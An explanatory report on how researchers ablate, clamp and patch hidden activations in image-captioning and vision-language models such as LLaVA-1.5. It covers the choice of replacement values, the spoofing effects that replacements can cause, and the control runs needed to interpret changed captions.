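# Ablating and perturbing hidden activations in image-captioning networks

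## How does a captioning network turn an image into a sentence?

An image-captioning network is a neural network that takes a picture and produces a sentence describing it. Its two main parts are an encoder, which turns the picture into activations, and a decoder, which turns those activations into words. Activations are the numbers that the hidden parts of a network compute for a given input. Nobody assigns meanings to individual activations, so researchers learn what information one carries by changing it while the network runs and reading the new caption. The most common change is ablation, which replaces the activation with a value that does not depend on what the current image shows at the corresponding location.

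In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins an image encoder to a large language model. They chose photographs with a single small object of some kind, replaced each vector representing the object's part of the image or its immediate surroundings (33 vectors on average) with an average vector, and asked the model to describe the image again. About 72% of the descriptions that had named the object no longer did. Replacing 40 random vectors removed the object from only about 2%.

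The network may store an object at the object's position, but the experiment does not establish this. It overwrote vectors at one point, after the encoder had finished, and measured the effect in sentences from a language model that can write fluently with no picture at all. The interpretation of a lost word therefore depends on where the vectors were changed and on which parts of the network lie between that point and the sentence.

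### A convolutional encoder with a recurrent decoder

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) introduced an early captioner built as a single trainable network. Its encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values it covers, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, for example $y = \max(0, w \cdot x + b)$. Each filter produces a map of numbers that are high where its pattern matches and low elsewhere. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps. In this report, a unit is one whole map, also called a channel, or a single coordinate in layers without a spatial layout.

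ResNet-152, a common encoder of this type, ends with 2,048 maps. A pooling step averages each map over all positions, so the decoder receives a vector of 2,048 numbers for the entire picture. In *End-to-end Image Captioning Exploits Multimodal Distributional Similarity*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) used this vector and, for comparison, a 4,096-number vector from the older VGG19 network. Averaging discards position, so an experimenter who wants to ablate one corner of the image has to do it before the pooling step. Both encoders had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories before they were used for captioning, and Vinyals and colleagues left their own encoder's pretrained weights unchanged because changing them made the captions worse. Classification therefore shaped the units in these encoders more than captioning did.

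The decoder is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. The usual variety is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It holds a memory cell that it updates by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is new content and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, with entries between 0 and 1, set how much old content stays and how much new content enters ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). In Vinyals and colleagues' model the image vector, mapped to 512 numbers, is the first input. A start word follows, and after that each input is the 512-number vector of the previous word.

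At every step a final layer gives each word in the vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Greedy decoding takes the most probable word, feeds it back in and repeats until a special stop word comes out on top. Beam search instead keeps the $k$ best partial sentences at each step. Vinyals and colleagues used $k = 20$; greedy decoding cost them about two points of BLEU, a score that counts word sequences shared with human captions. Either way the probability of a sentence $S$ for an image $I$ is a product,

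$$p(S \mid I) = \prod_t p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \ldots, S_{t-1}),$$

and each factor depends on the picture and on the words so far. An altered activation can therefore change the seventh word directly, or only because it changed the third.

A captioning network can feed the image into its recurrent network or combine the image with that network's output. Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2017), in *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator*, call these designs inject and merge. An inject design uses the image vector as the recurrent network's initial state, as its first input or as an extra input beside every word, so the hidden state mixes picture and text. In a merge design, the recurrent network processes only words. A later layer joins its state to the image vector, for instance by placing the two end to end, and computes scores for the next word from the pair. The choice made little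 difference to caption quality in their comparison, although Tanti (2019), in *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models*, found the initial-state version best on both automatic and human ratings.

Where the image enters the network greatly affects what an intervention does. If the image enters once, ablating its vector directly alters a single step, and the effect has to survive every later update of the hidden state. If the image merges late, the altered vector directly affects each word, while the hidden state contains nothing about the image beyond what the chosen words reveal. Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018) tested this in *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators* by pairing a caption's opening words with the wrong image. The swap had less effect as the caption grew, except for peaks at nouns, and it changed the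 mixed state of the inject designs less than the joined vector of the merge design.

Some recurrent captioners also keep the spatial layout of the image. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) skips the final pooling and gives the decoder a 14 × 14 grid of 512-number vectors, one for each of 196 locations. Before each word, a small network scores every location against the current hidden state, a softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ti}$, and the decoder receives the weighted average $\sum_i \alpha_{ti} a_i$ of the location vectors $a_i$. An experimenter can therefore ablate a location as well as a unit, but the locations are not sharply separated, because the image regions that feed neighbouring ones overlap heavily.

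### From image patches to a language model

In the LLaVA family, both the image encoder and the language model are transformers. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) connected CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna through a single trained matrix. Its follow-up, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image resolution to produce LLaVA-1.5. The layout has lasted, and *Script* (2025) describes the successor to InternVL2.5 as keeping the same sequence of vision transformer, small connecting network and language model.

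A picture enters LLaVA-1.5 as a square of 336 × 336 pixels. The image encoder, CLIP, cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives the 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). Each patch gets a vector of 1,024 numbers, which the encoder's 24 layers revise in turn. CLIP was trained to match pictures with texts, so an image and its description end up with similar vectors, but it was not trained to write sentences.

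LLaVA-1.5 takes its patch vectors from the second-to-last layer of its CLIP encoder, as *OnceSelect* (2026) specifies in its training set-up. In the original LLaVA experiments, features from before the last layer gave 90.92% accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, compared with 89.96% for last-layer features. Liu and colleagues suspected that the last layer favours global properties of the image over local detail. In LLaVA-1.5, the output of CLIP's last layer never reaches the decoder, so ablating that layer does not change the caption.

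The projector, a small trained network between the image encoder and the language model, then maps each 1,024-number vector to 4,096 numbers, the size of the word vectors in the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The 576 resulting vectors are the visual tokens. They join the vectors of the prompt's words in one sequence, which the language model continues word by word, much as the LSTM does. Visual tokens have the same format as word vectors, but Neo and colleagues note that they make no sense when decoded directly through the model's vocabulary. In the original LLaVA, training first adjusted only the projector, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, and then the projector and language model together. The encoder stayed frozen throughout.

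Two features of transformers matter for ablation. The first concerns how a layer changes a vector. At position $i$, layer $l$ computes

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $a_i^l$ is the output of attention and $f_i^l$ that of a feed-forward network acting on this position alone. Each layer adds to the vector and passes the old content along, and for this reason researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

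Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. It computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each position's vector. For a receiving position $i$, a softmax of $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ over the sending positions $j$ gives the weights, where $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. Position $i$ then receives the weighted sum of the values $v_j$. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned projections for queries, keys and values.

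In CLIP, every patch can draw on every other patch. A patch vector goes through more than twenty rounds of this mixing before it leaves the encoder, so it reflects other patches as well as its own 196 pixels. In the language model, a mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The position that predicts the next word therefore gets its image content through attention, either directly from the visual tokens or through positions in between. In a second experiment, Neo and colleagues cut the connections between chosen pairs of positions by setting the corresponding mask entries to minus infinity, which forced those attention weights to zero without directly changing either position's vector.

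### Where an experimenter can intervene

| Site | What changes | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One coordinate of a layer, or one whole map in a convolutional layer | Other units, which may carry the same content |
| Visual token | The whole vector for one patch | Other patches, with anything attention has already copied to them |
| Attention head | What one head adds to the residual stream, or one of its connections | The other heads and the feed-forward networks |
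| Direction or feature | The part of a vector that lies along one direction | Everything at right angles to that direction |
| Whole layer | All of a layer's activations, or everything the layer adds | In the second case, the residual stream that bypasses it |

To remove a direction $v$ of length one from an activation $h$, the experimenter replaces $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$. A feature is a direction from the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few dictionary entries.

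An experimenter can intervene in the encoder's hidden layers, on the encoder's output, on the projector's output or inside the decoder, and this choice of stage matters as much as the choice of site. Many experiments on "visual representations" take place at the projector's output or later. Neo and colleagues state that they study the language-model part, which holds more than 95% of the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They inserted their average vector after the encoder and projector had finished, so the result identifies the visual tokens on which the decoder relies to name an object, but not how the encoder put the information there. Changing an early encoder layer would test that more directly, but the layers above might then restore the missing content from neighbouring patches or spread the damage.

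The newer method in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) takes activations from every fourth layer of CLIP and adds them at every fourth of Vicuna's 32 layers, so there is no single point where all image content enters the language model. High-resolution variants cut the picture into tiles and encode each separately. The version in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* also supplies a reduced copy of the full image, so an object has tokens from both a tile and the reduced copy, and ablating one set leaves the other intact.

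### The caption as a measuring instrument

Captions are a useful readout because anyone can read them and they can reveal effects of an ablation that the experimenter had not thought to test, such as a change in a colour, an action or a spatial relation. A captioner freely combines words from a vocabulary of thousands (10,000 in Xu and colleagues' model), whereas a classifier's output can only change among a fixed list of categories.

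The caption is also a coarse measure of an ablation's effect, because it can stay the same after a large change in word probabilities and change after a small one. Suppose that "dog" has a score of 5 and "cat" a score of 4, with every other word far behind. The softmax gives "dog" a probability of 73%. An ablation that lowers the score of "dog" to 4.1 cuts this to about 52%, but greedy decoding still outputs "dog". Lowering the score by a further 0.2 cuts the probability only to about 48%, but the output changes to "cat".

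Changed wording can be just as misleading. *Understanding Cross-modal Interactions in V&L Models that Generate Scene Descriptions* (2022) reports that after a visual ablation, captions about objects changed 41% of the time and captions about whole scenes 13%. Many of the changes were trivial, such as a different function word or a more generic noun for the scene. The language prior, the decoder's tendency to produce words that are likely from the text alone, can also keep an object in the caption after its image content has been removed. Stock phrasing adds to the problem, since 80% of the top-ranked captions in Vinyals and colleagues' system appeared word for word in the training set.

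Madhyastha and colleagues compressed the 2,048-number ResNet vector to 80 numbers and found that scores on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, barely changed (0.75 against 0.74). They concluded that captioners do not use the full vector. But they trained a separate captioner on each kind of input, so the result shows only that 80 numbers are enough to learn the task. A network trained on all 2,048 may still depend on every one of them.

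### Two meanings of "ablation study"

The interventions described here differ in the same way from what most machine-learning papers call an ablation study, in which researchers remove or replace a component, train the changed model and compare scores. *Visual Instruction Tuning* reports that skipping the first training stage lowers accuracy on ScienceQA by 5.11 points, and that using a 7-billion-parameter language model instead of the 13-billion one lowers it by 1.08. Such figures help a designer decide what to build. They show little about what a finished network uses, because a model trained without a component can learn to compensate for its absence, which a network that loses the component after training has no chance to do.

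*Learning to Collocate Visual-Linguistic Neural Modules for Image Captioning* (2022) includes both a design comparison and an intervention. The model's encoder has four modules, one of them meant for attributes such as colour. For the design comparison, the researchers built captioners with only one visual module. For the intervention, they trained the full model, cut off one module at test time and counted how many words of the matching type remained in the captions. Only the intervention can show whether the trained captioner got its attribute words from the attribute module.

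## What is put in place of an activation when it is ablated or clamped?

The value that replaces an activation can reverse a conclusion. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied registers, which are extra vectors that some image encoders carry alongside the patch vectors and that don't represent any part of the image. In the encoder DINOv3, setting the four registers to zero cut the accuracy of a classifier trained on the encoder's output from 62.0% to 25.4%, while setting them to their average values left it at 62.1%. Zeroing therefore makes the registers look indispensable, even though their image-specific content appears not to matter.

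### The operations

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses a notation that fits all the common operations. Let $M(x)$ be the network's output for image $x$, and $A(x)$ the activation under study. $M_A(x, a)$ is the output when the experimenter sets that activation to $a$ and the later layers recompute everything that depends on it. In the table, $X'$ is an image drawn at random from a reference set, $x'$ is an image the experimenter picked, and $v$ is a vector of length one.

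| Operation | Value used in place of $A(x)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What happens if this component contributes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $\mu = \mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | Does the output depend on how this image differs from the average one? |
| Resample ablation | $A(X')$ | What happens if the component carries some other image's content? |
| Optimal ablation | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\, L(M_A(X,a), M(X))$ | How well can the network do with a fixed value here? |
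| Gaussian noise | $A(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ | How much inaccuracy here does the output tolerate? |
| Clamping | a chosen constant $c$ | What does the network write when this unit is held at this level? |
| Projecting out a direction | $A(x) - (A(x) \cdot v)\,v$ | Does the output depend on this direction? |
| Activation patching | $A(x')$ | Does this component carry the difference between two particular images? |

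The loss $L$ in optimal ablation measures how far the altered output is from the original. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Several of these operations overlap. Zero, mean and optimal ablation are all forms of clamping, because each holds the activation at the same value for every image. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) defines ablation as clamping to a fixed value. Resample ablation and activation patching both copy an activation from another image, chosen at random in resampling and deliberately in patching. Li and Janson call added noise a partial ablation because the original activation remains in the sum, and they reserve "total" for replacements that are statistically independent of the image.

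An activation can be written as its average plus a deviation, $A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, points out that zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, explain that in a residual stream, zeroing a component's output is equivalent to deleting the component, and replacing the output with its mean is equivalent to replacing the component with a constant.

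Zero ablation is thus suited to testing whether a part can be removed, and mean ablation to finding out what the part contributes about a particular image. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation on heads as a deliberately aggressive test, partly because mean ablation hardly distinguished one group of heads from another in its pilot experiments.

### A unit that affects two words

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose an encoder unit's value $h$ is 6 on photographs of dogs and averages 4 over a reference set. The log-odds that the caption contains "dog" are $1.5(h - 5)$, and the log-odds that it contains "grass" are $h - 4$. Log-odds of $z$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which gives the following results for a dog photograph.

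| Condition | $h$ | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |

Mean ablation sets the unit to 4 and zero ablation sets it to 0. Neither value depends on the photograph, so both ablations delete the same information. The probability of "dog" is 0.18 under mean ablation and 0.0006 under zero ablation, and this difference must come from the inserted value. Someone who tried only zero ablation would greatly overstate how much the caption relies on the unit's information about dogs.

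Zeroing also changes the probability of "grass". Mean ablation leaves it at 0.5, but zeroing reduces it to almost zero, although nothing in the photograph suggests that grass is absent. If the unit's activation never falls below 2 on the reference images, then even the least dog-like of them gives "grass" a probability of at least 0.12, so zeroing produces a caption that fits no image in the set.

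### Clamping a unit and removing a direction

Clamping can set a unit high as well as low. Clamping the same unit at 10 while the network processes a photograph of a kitchen raises "dog" to 0.9994 and "grass" to 0.998. The unit can evidently produce both words, but it may not do so in ordinary use, since no photograph may ever drive it to 10. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

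For a feature of a sparse autoencoder, clamping changes the underlying activation $h$ along one direction. If the feature has activity $f_j(h)$ and dictionary direction $d_j$, the new activation is

$$h' = h + (c - f_j(h))\, d_j.$$

This form leaves everything else in $h$ alone, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Projecting out a direction amounts to zero ablation in a rotated coordinate system, and it has the same weakness. If activations have an average component of 4 along $v$, projection moves every one of them to 0 along $v$, just as zeroing did to the dog unit. The corresponding mean ablation puts the average component back:

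$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + (\mu \cdot v)\,v.$$

Li and Janson extend the idea to a subspace spanned by several directions. To test whether only the part of an activation inside a subspace $W$ matters, they propose keeping that part and replacing the rest with an optimal constant.

Patching can also act along a single direction $v$. Given a source image and a target image, the experimenter sets $h' = h_{\text{target}} + ((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}) \cdot v)\,v$, which transfers the source's value along $v$ and leaves the rest of the target's activation unchanged.

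### Activation patching

Patching usually involves three runs of the network. Take a clean image of a dog on a lawn and a corrupted image of a cat on the same lawn. In the clean run the experimenter records the hidden activations. The corrupted run shows what the network writes about the cat without any intervention. In the patched run the network processes the cat image again, but the experimenter overwrites one component with its recorded value from the dog image. If $p$ is the probability of "dog" in each run, the recovered fraction is

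$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

With probabilities of 0.82 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.46 in the patched run, $R$ is 0.36/0.72, or one half. A value of 0 means the patch restored none of the lost probability, and 1 means it restored all of it. $R$ can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted probabilities are nearly equal. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend computing the same ratio on the difference between the scores of the two competing answers, here "dog" and "cat", because measuring probabilities can miss components that work against the correct answer.

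The result also depends on the direction of the copy. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish copying clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from copying corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the decoder writes "dog" only when two components both carry dog content. Copying one component's activation from the dog run into the cat run does not produce the word, but copying either one from the cat run into the dog run removes it. If either component is enough alone, copying one into the cat run produces "dog", and copying one into the dog run has no effect. A component may therefore contribute to the behaviour even if copying its activation in one direction changes nothing.

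An activation copied from a late layer of the clean run contains the results of every clean layer before it, so a high recovered fraction does not mean that the content originated in the patched layer.

Patching also requires a choice of corrupted input. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted patching to BLIP, a model that combines an image encoder with text transformers, and had it answer questions about the colours of things in photographs. They multiplied the vectors at all 577 positions in the encoder's output by random noise with mean 1 and an adjustable standard deviation, rather than using a second image. As the standard deviation increased from 0.1 to 30, the average recovered fraction declined, and it was negative at a few settings. They chose 5 because weaker noise made recovery trivial and stronger noise made it impossible.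 The recovered fraction in such an experiment therefore depends partly on the noise level.

Noise can also change which parts of a network look important. In the language model GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the words that named a subject with swapping in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The peak importance of the feed-forward layers was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. In a smaller GPT-2 model, noise made one attention head look harmful, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the network's normal mechanisms by giving the early layers inputs unlike any they were trained on, but they describe their evidence as tentative. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) reports a similar discrepancy for images. In BLIP, swapping in a similar picture made the middle feed-forward layers look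 important, while Gaussian noise made the later ones look important.

A swap can reveal fewer components than noise can, because it detects only those that handle the difference between the two inputs. If one image shows a dog and the other shows a cat on the same lawn, a swap will not find the components that represent "lawn", or those that represent "animal" without distinguishing the species. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an advantage, as long as the experimenter keeps track of what the two inputs have in common.

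### Deleting information and sending a false signal

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. One is deletion, the loss of whatever information about the image the original activation carried. The other is spoofing, in which the inserted value acts as a misleading signal. It may cause the later layers to process the image as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the remaining activations and put those layers in a state that never arose in training.

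Their example is a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If that information is deleted, the sensible output is 50% for each label, and the KL loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. The inserted activation is one the network normally produces, so using ordinary values does not prevent spoofing.

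The dog unit can be used to roughly measure the two effects. Suppose that half of the reference images show dogs and give the unit an activation of 6, while the other half give it 2, which keeps the average at 4. The expected KL loss over the reference set, adding the losses for "dog" and "grass", is 4.5 for zero ablation, 2.0 for resampling and 0.88 for the mean. The best constant activation is about 4.5, which has a loss of 0.79 and, on a dog photograph, gives "dog" a probability of 0.33 and "grass" 0.63. None of these replacements retains any information about the image, so any loss above 0.79 is due to spoofing, which accounts for more than four fifths of the loss under zero ablation.

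Optimal ablation generalises this calculation. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is the average of their losses and cannot be lower than that of the best constant. Optimal ablation therefore gives the smallest loss of any total ablation, and Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under every other method to spoofing. In practice, they start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

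They tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each of 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks separately. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components agreed best with the ranking from patching in activations from sentences with other names. The rank correlation was 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

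The method limits spoofing but does not eliminate it, since any value an activation can take may convey information to the later layers. It also requires a separate optimisation for each component. Another remedy is training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero so that the later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. But Li and Janson warn that this changes the network under study and encourages it to spread the same computation over many components.

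### Activations the later layers never met

Zero was a poor choice for the dog unit because it lay outside the unit's range. But values that are each normal on their own can still form an abnormal combination, as Grant and colleagues prove with an example. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one image gives the point $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Copying the first coordinate of the first image's activation into the second's produces $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. With enough patches, activations can leave a region of any shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured the activations produced by three common techniques, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, and found that all three shifted activations away from the natural distribution.

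Li and Janson argue that almost any change to a single unit is off-distribution, because the other units in its layer nearly determine its value. If so, being off-distribution cannot by itself discredit an experiment. The consequences depend on how later layers process the change. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding a shift $u$ with $Wu = 0$ does not affect the result, since $W(h + u) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a case pernicious when the altered activation activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. The output may then match the experimenter's hypothesis for the wrong reason. For example, clamping a unit could add "dog" to a caption through a pathway that no photograph of a dog uses.

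Parodi and colleagues measured how far their replacements disturbed the rest of the encoder. Besides zeros and averages, they tried random noise with the same mean and variance as real registers, and registers shuffled between images, making each replacement after every layer. In DINOv3, zeroing reduced the cosine similarity between the altered and original patch vectors to 0.58, while the other replacements kept it at 0.998 or above. Zeroing also shifted attention patterns in the last layer more than a hundred times as far as averaging did. Zeroing hurt performance, but the other replacements kept classification, matching of image regions and segmentation within about one percentage point of normal.

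Replacing an activation with its average can do as much damage as zeroing it. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the encoder's summary vector with its average, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeroing and equal to chance among 1,000 classes. The classifier takes that vector as its direct input, so replacing it with any constant must have this effect. The comparison confirms that averaging removes image-specific content where a task needs it, which makes the null result for the registers more convincing. However, none of the tests involved captions, and a language decoder might use the registers in a way that these classifiers do not.

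### When zero does less damage than the mean

Morcos and colleagues found the opposite pattern in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They ablated more and more channels until none remained. Setting channels to zero was significantly less damaging than setting them to their averages, which they computed separately for each position in the map, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

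The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of network represent the absence of a pattern differently. Every hidden layer in Morcos and colleagues' networks applies the rectifying function $\max(0, z)$, so zero is a unit's normal output when its pattern is missing. Suppose such a unit outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest. Its average is 1, a value it may never take, and inserting that value everywhere is like putting a faint trace of the pattern in every image. When hundreds of channels are set to their averages, the later layers receive faint traces of hundreds of patterns at once.

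In a transformer's residual stream, zero has no such meaning. A component's output typically has a nonzero mean, and the later layers have adapted to that constant in training. Zeroing the component removes both the constant and the information. Nobody has isolated this explanation in a controlled comparison of the two architectures, but if it is right, the gap between zero and mean ablation should shrink in transformers wherever activations centre on zero.

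*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) reports results that fit the prediction. The paper ablates individual coordinates inside attention heads, most of which have roughly symmetric distributions around zero. In a vision transformer with an accuracy of 80.3%, replacing a random half of these coordinates with either zeros or their averages reduced accuracy to about 48.7%. Using values from an image of random pixels instead reduced it to 39.3%. In the language model Mistral 7B, ablating half the coordinates reduced accuracy from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros, 49.7% with averages and 51.3% with the paper's own method, which sets each coordinate to its most frequent value. For a rectified unit that is usually inactive, the most frequent value is zero, so this method would set it to zero, as Morcos and colleagues did.

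The distribution of an activation is a better guide to choosing its replacement value than the type of network is. The right choice can change between layers even within one convolutional captioner. Zero is common at individual positions of a rectified map, but after pooling over the whole map, a unit is zero only if every position in the map is zero.

### What the reference set leaves in place

The results of mean and resample ablation depend on the reference images that supply the replacement values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that both operations delete information that varies across the reference set and preserve information that is constant across it. If every reference image shows a dog, the dog unit's average is 6. Mean ablation then leaves "dog" at 0.82, and the unit appears irrelevant. Optimal ablation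 over the same set would also choose 6. With a varied set, the average is 4 and the unit's effect on "dog" becomes visible.

Researchers can choose the reference images to control what an ablation removes. If they replace an activation from a dog picture with its average over outdoor photographs without dogs, they keep whatever it encodes about being outdoors and remove what distinguishes the dog picture. The result then concerns only how dog pictures differ from other outdoor scenes. The average vector in Neo and colleagues' experiment on LLaVA-1.5 likewise preserved anything the averaged vectors had in common.

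It also matters whether each position is averaged separately. In LLaVA-1.5, a separate average for each of the 576 visual tokens would retain what is typical of each place in a photograph, such as sky near the top, which a single average over all positions would lose. Li and Janson had a related problem because their sentences differed in length. Only the longest sentence reached the last position, so the average there would have been that sentence's own activation. They pooled the late positions to prevent this. The number of images can matter much less. When Parodi and colleagues varied it from 100 to 5,000, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

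Some experimenters replace the activation with an average taken from the same image. Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, replaced the vectors at an object's position in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, with the average of all the image's visual tokens at the same layer. This keeps the general character of the scene and is meant to remove only the object. But the average includes the object's own tokens. An object that fills half the image supplies half of the average, so the method probably understates the importance of large objects.

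### Repeating an analysis with another replacement

Since no replacement is neutral everywhere, several studies from 2026 repeat their main analysis with a different one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for sets of components responsible for six tasks in five language models, and measured how far accuracy fell when they ablated each set. They replaced activations with zeros in the main experiments, and then with averages over altered versions of the task's inputs. The accuracy drops from the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the neurons were selected. Correlations this high mean that the ablations that do more harm with one replacement largely do more harm with the other, even if the amounts differ.

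*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check on weights, the network's trained parameters, rather than activations. Replacing weights with their overall average had almost the same effect on the predicted words as replacing them with zeros, which is unsurprising because the average was tiny compared with the weights. Using averages over single rows or columns of the weight matrix had an effect of about the same size but made the generated text more variable.

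Gupta and colleagues ran the check closest to captioning, and its result was mixed. They compared how much the ablation hurt correct and incorrect answers for different types of question. When they used zero vectors instead of the image's average vector, the difference remained significant for questions about relations between objects, and there was still none for questions that filter objects by an attribute. Questions that ask the model to choose between two alternatives showed a difference only with zeros ($p = 0.04$). Zeroing may have created that difference by disturbing the later layers, but one result of this strength among seven question types could also be due to chance.

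## How can one tell whether a changed caption reflects lost image content?

A word can disappear from a caption after an ablation because the decoder no longer receives the image content the word describes. It can also disappear because the network now uses a synonym, begins the sentence differently or leaves out something it could still have described. A word can also stay in the caption even though the decoder no longer receives the corresponding image content. Telling these cases apart requires control runs and scores that depend on more than the wording of a single caption.

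### The experiment step by step

1. Choose a target concept, such as "dog", and a set of images that show it. Decide in advance which words count as naming it.
2. Run the unaltered network on each image. Record the caption and the probability of each word in it.
3. Keep the images for which the caption names the concept.
4. Run the network again, replace the chosen activations and let the later layers recompute.
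5. Decode a new caption with the same prompt, decoding method and length limit.
6. Score the new caption against the recorded one.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with equally many randomly chosen parts, with parts linked to an unrelated concept, and with an unedited run through the same software.
8. Compare the conditions image by image.

Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen activations shows how much damage any ablation of that size does. In Neo and colleagues' experiment on LLaVA-1.5, the 72% loss of object names would be weak evidence of lost image content without the comparison to random visual tokens, whose ablation caused a 2% loss.

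Checking how often captions still mention an unrelated concept shows whether the damage is specific. Suppose every photograph contains a dog and a sofa. If an ablation aimed at dogs removes "dog" from 70% of the captions and "sofa" from 65%, it has probably harmed captioning in general. If it removes "sofa" from only 5%, the effect is mostly limited to dogs.

In the unedited run, the software reads each activation and writes the same value back. The caption should stay identical, and any difference points to a fault in the code. Experiments that pass activations through a sparse autoencoder also need a control run in which the autoencoder reconstructs the activations but its features are left unchanged, because reconstruction errors alone can alter a caption.

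### Does the caption still name the object?

The most direct measure is whether the caption still names the object, but even this needs a rule for matching words to objects. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) provides one as part of CHAIR, a score for a related problem: the share of objects named in captions that the images do not contain. The rule covers 80 kinds of object in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. It turns nouns into the singular, maps synonyms onto the 80 kinds ("player" counts as "person") and avoids counting a "hot dog" as a dog.

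An ablation experiment can use the same kind of list, but the result depends on how broad the list is. If "puppy" does not count as "dog", a harmless change of wording looks like lost content. If "animal" does count, the experimenter will miss an ablation that removes the species and leaves the rest. Recording separately whether the caption mentions a dog and whether it mentions an animal avoids both errors.

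Omissions are harder to interpret because, as Rohrbach and colleagues note, captions are summaries and aren't expected to list everything in a picture. An ablation that shortens captions will remove some objects because there is less room for them. Checking the unrelated concept helps here too, since shorter captions should mention fewer sofas as well as fewer dogs.

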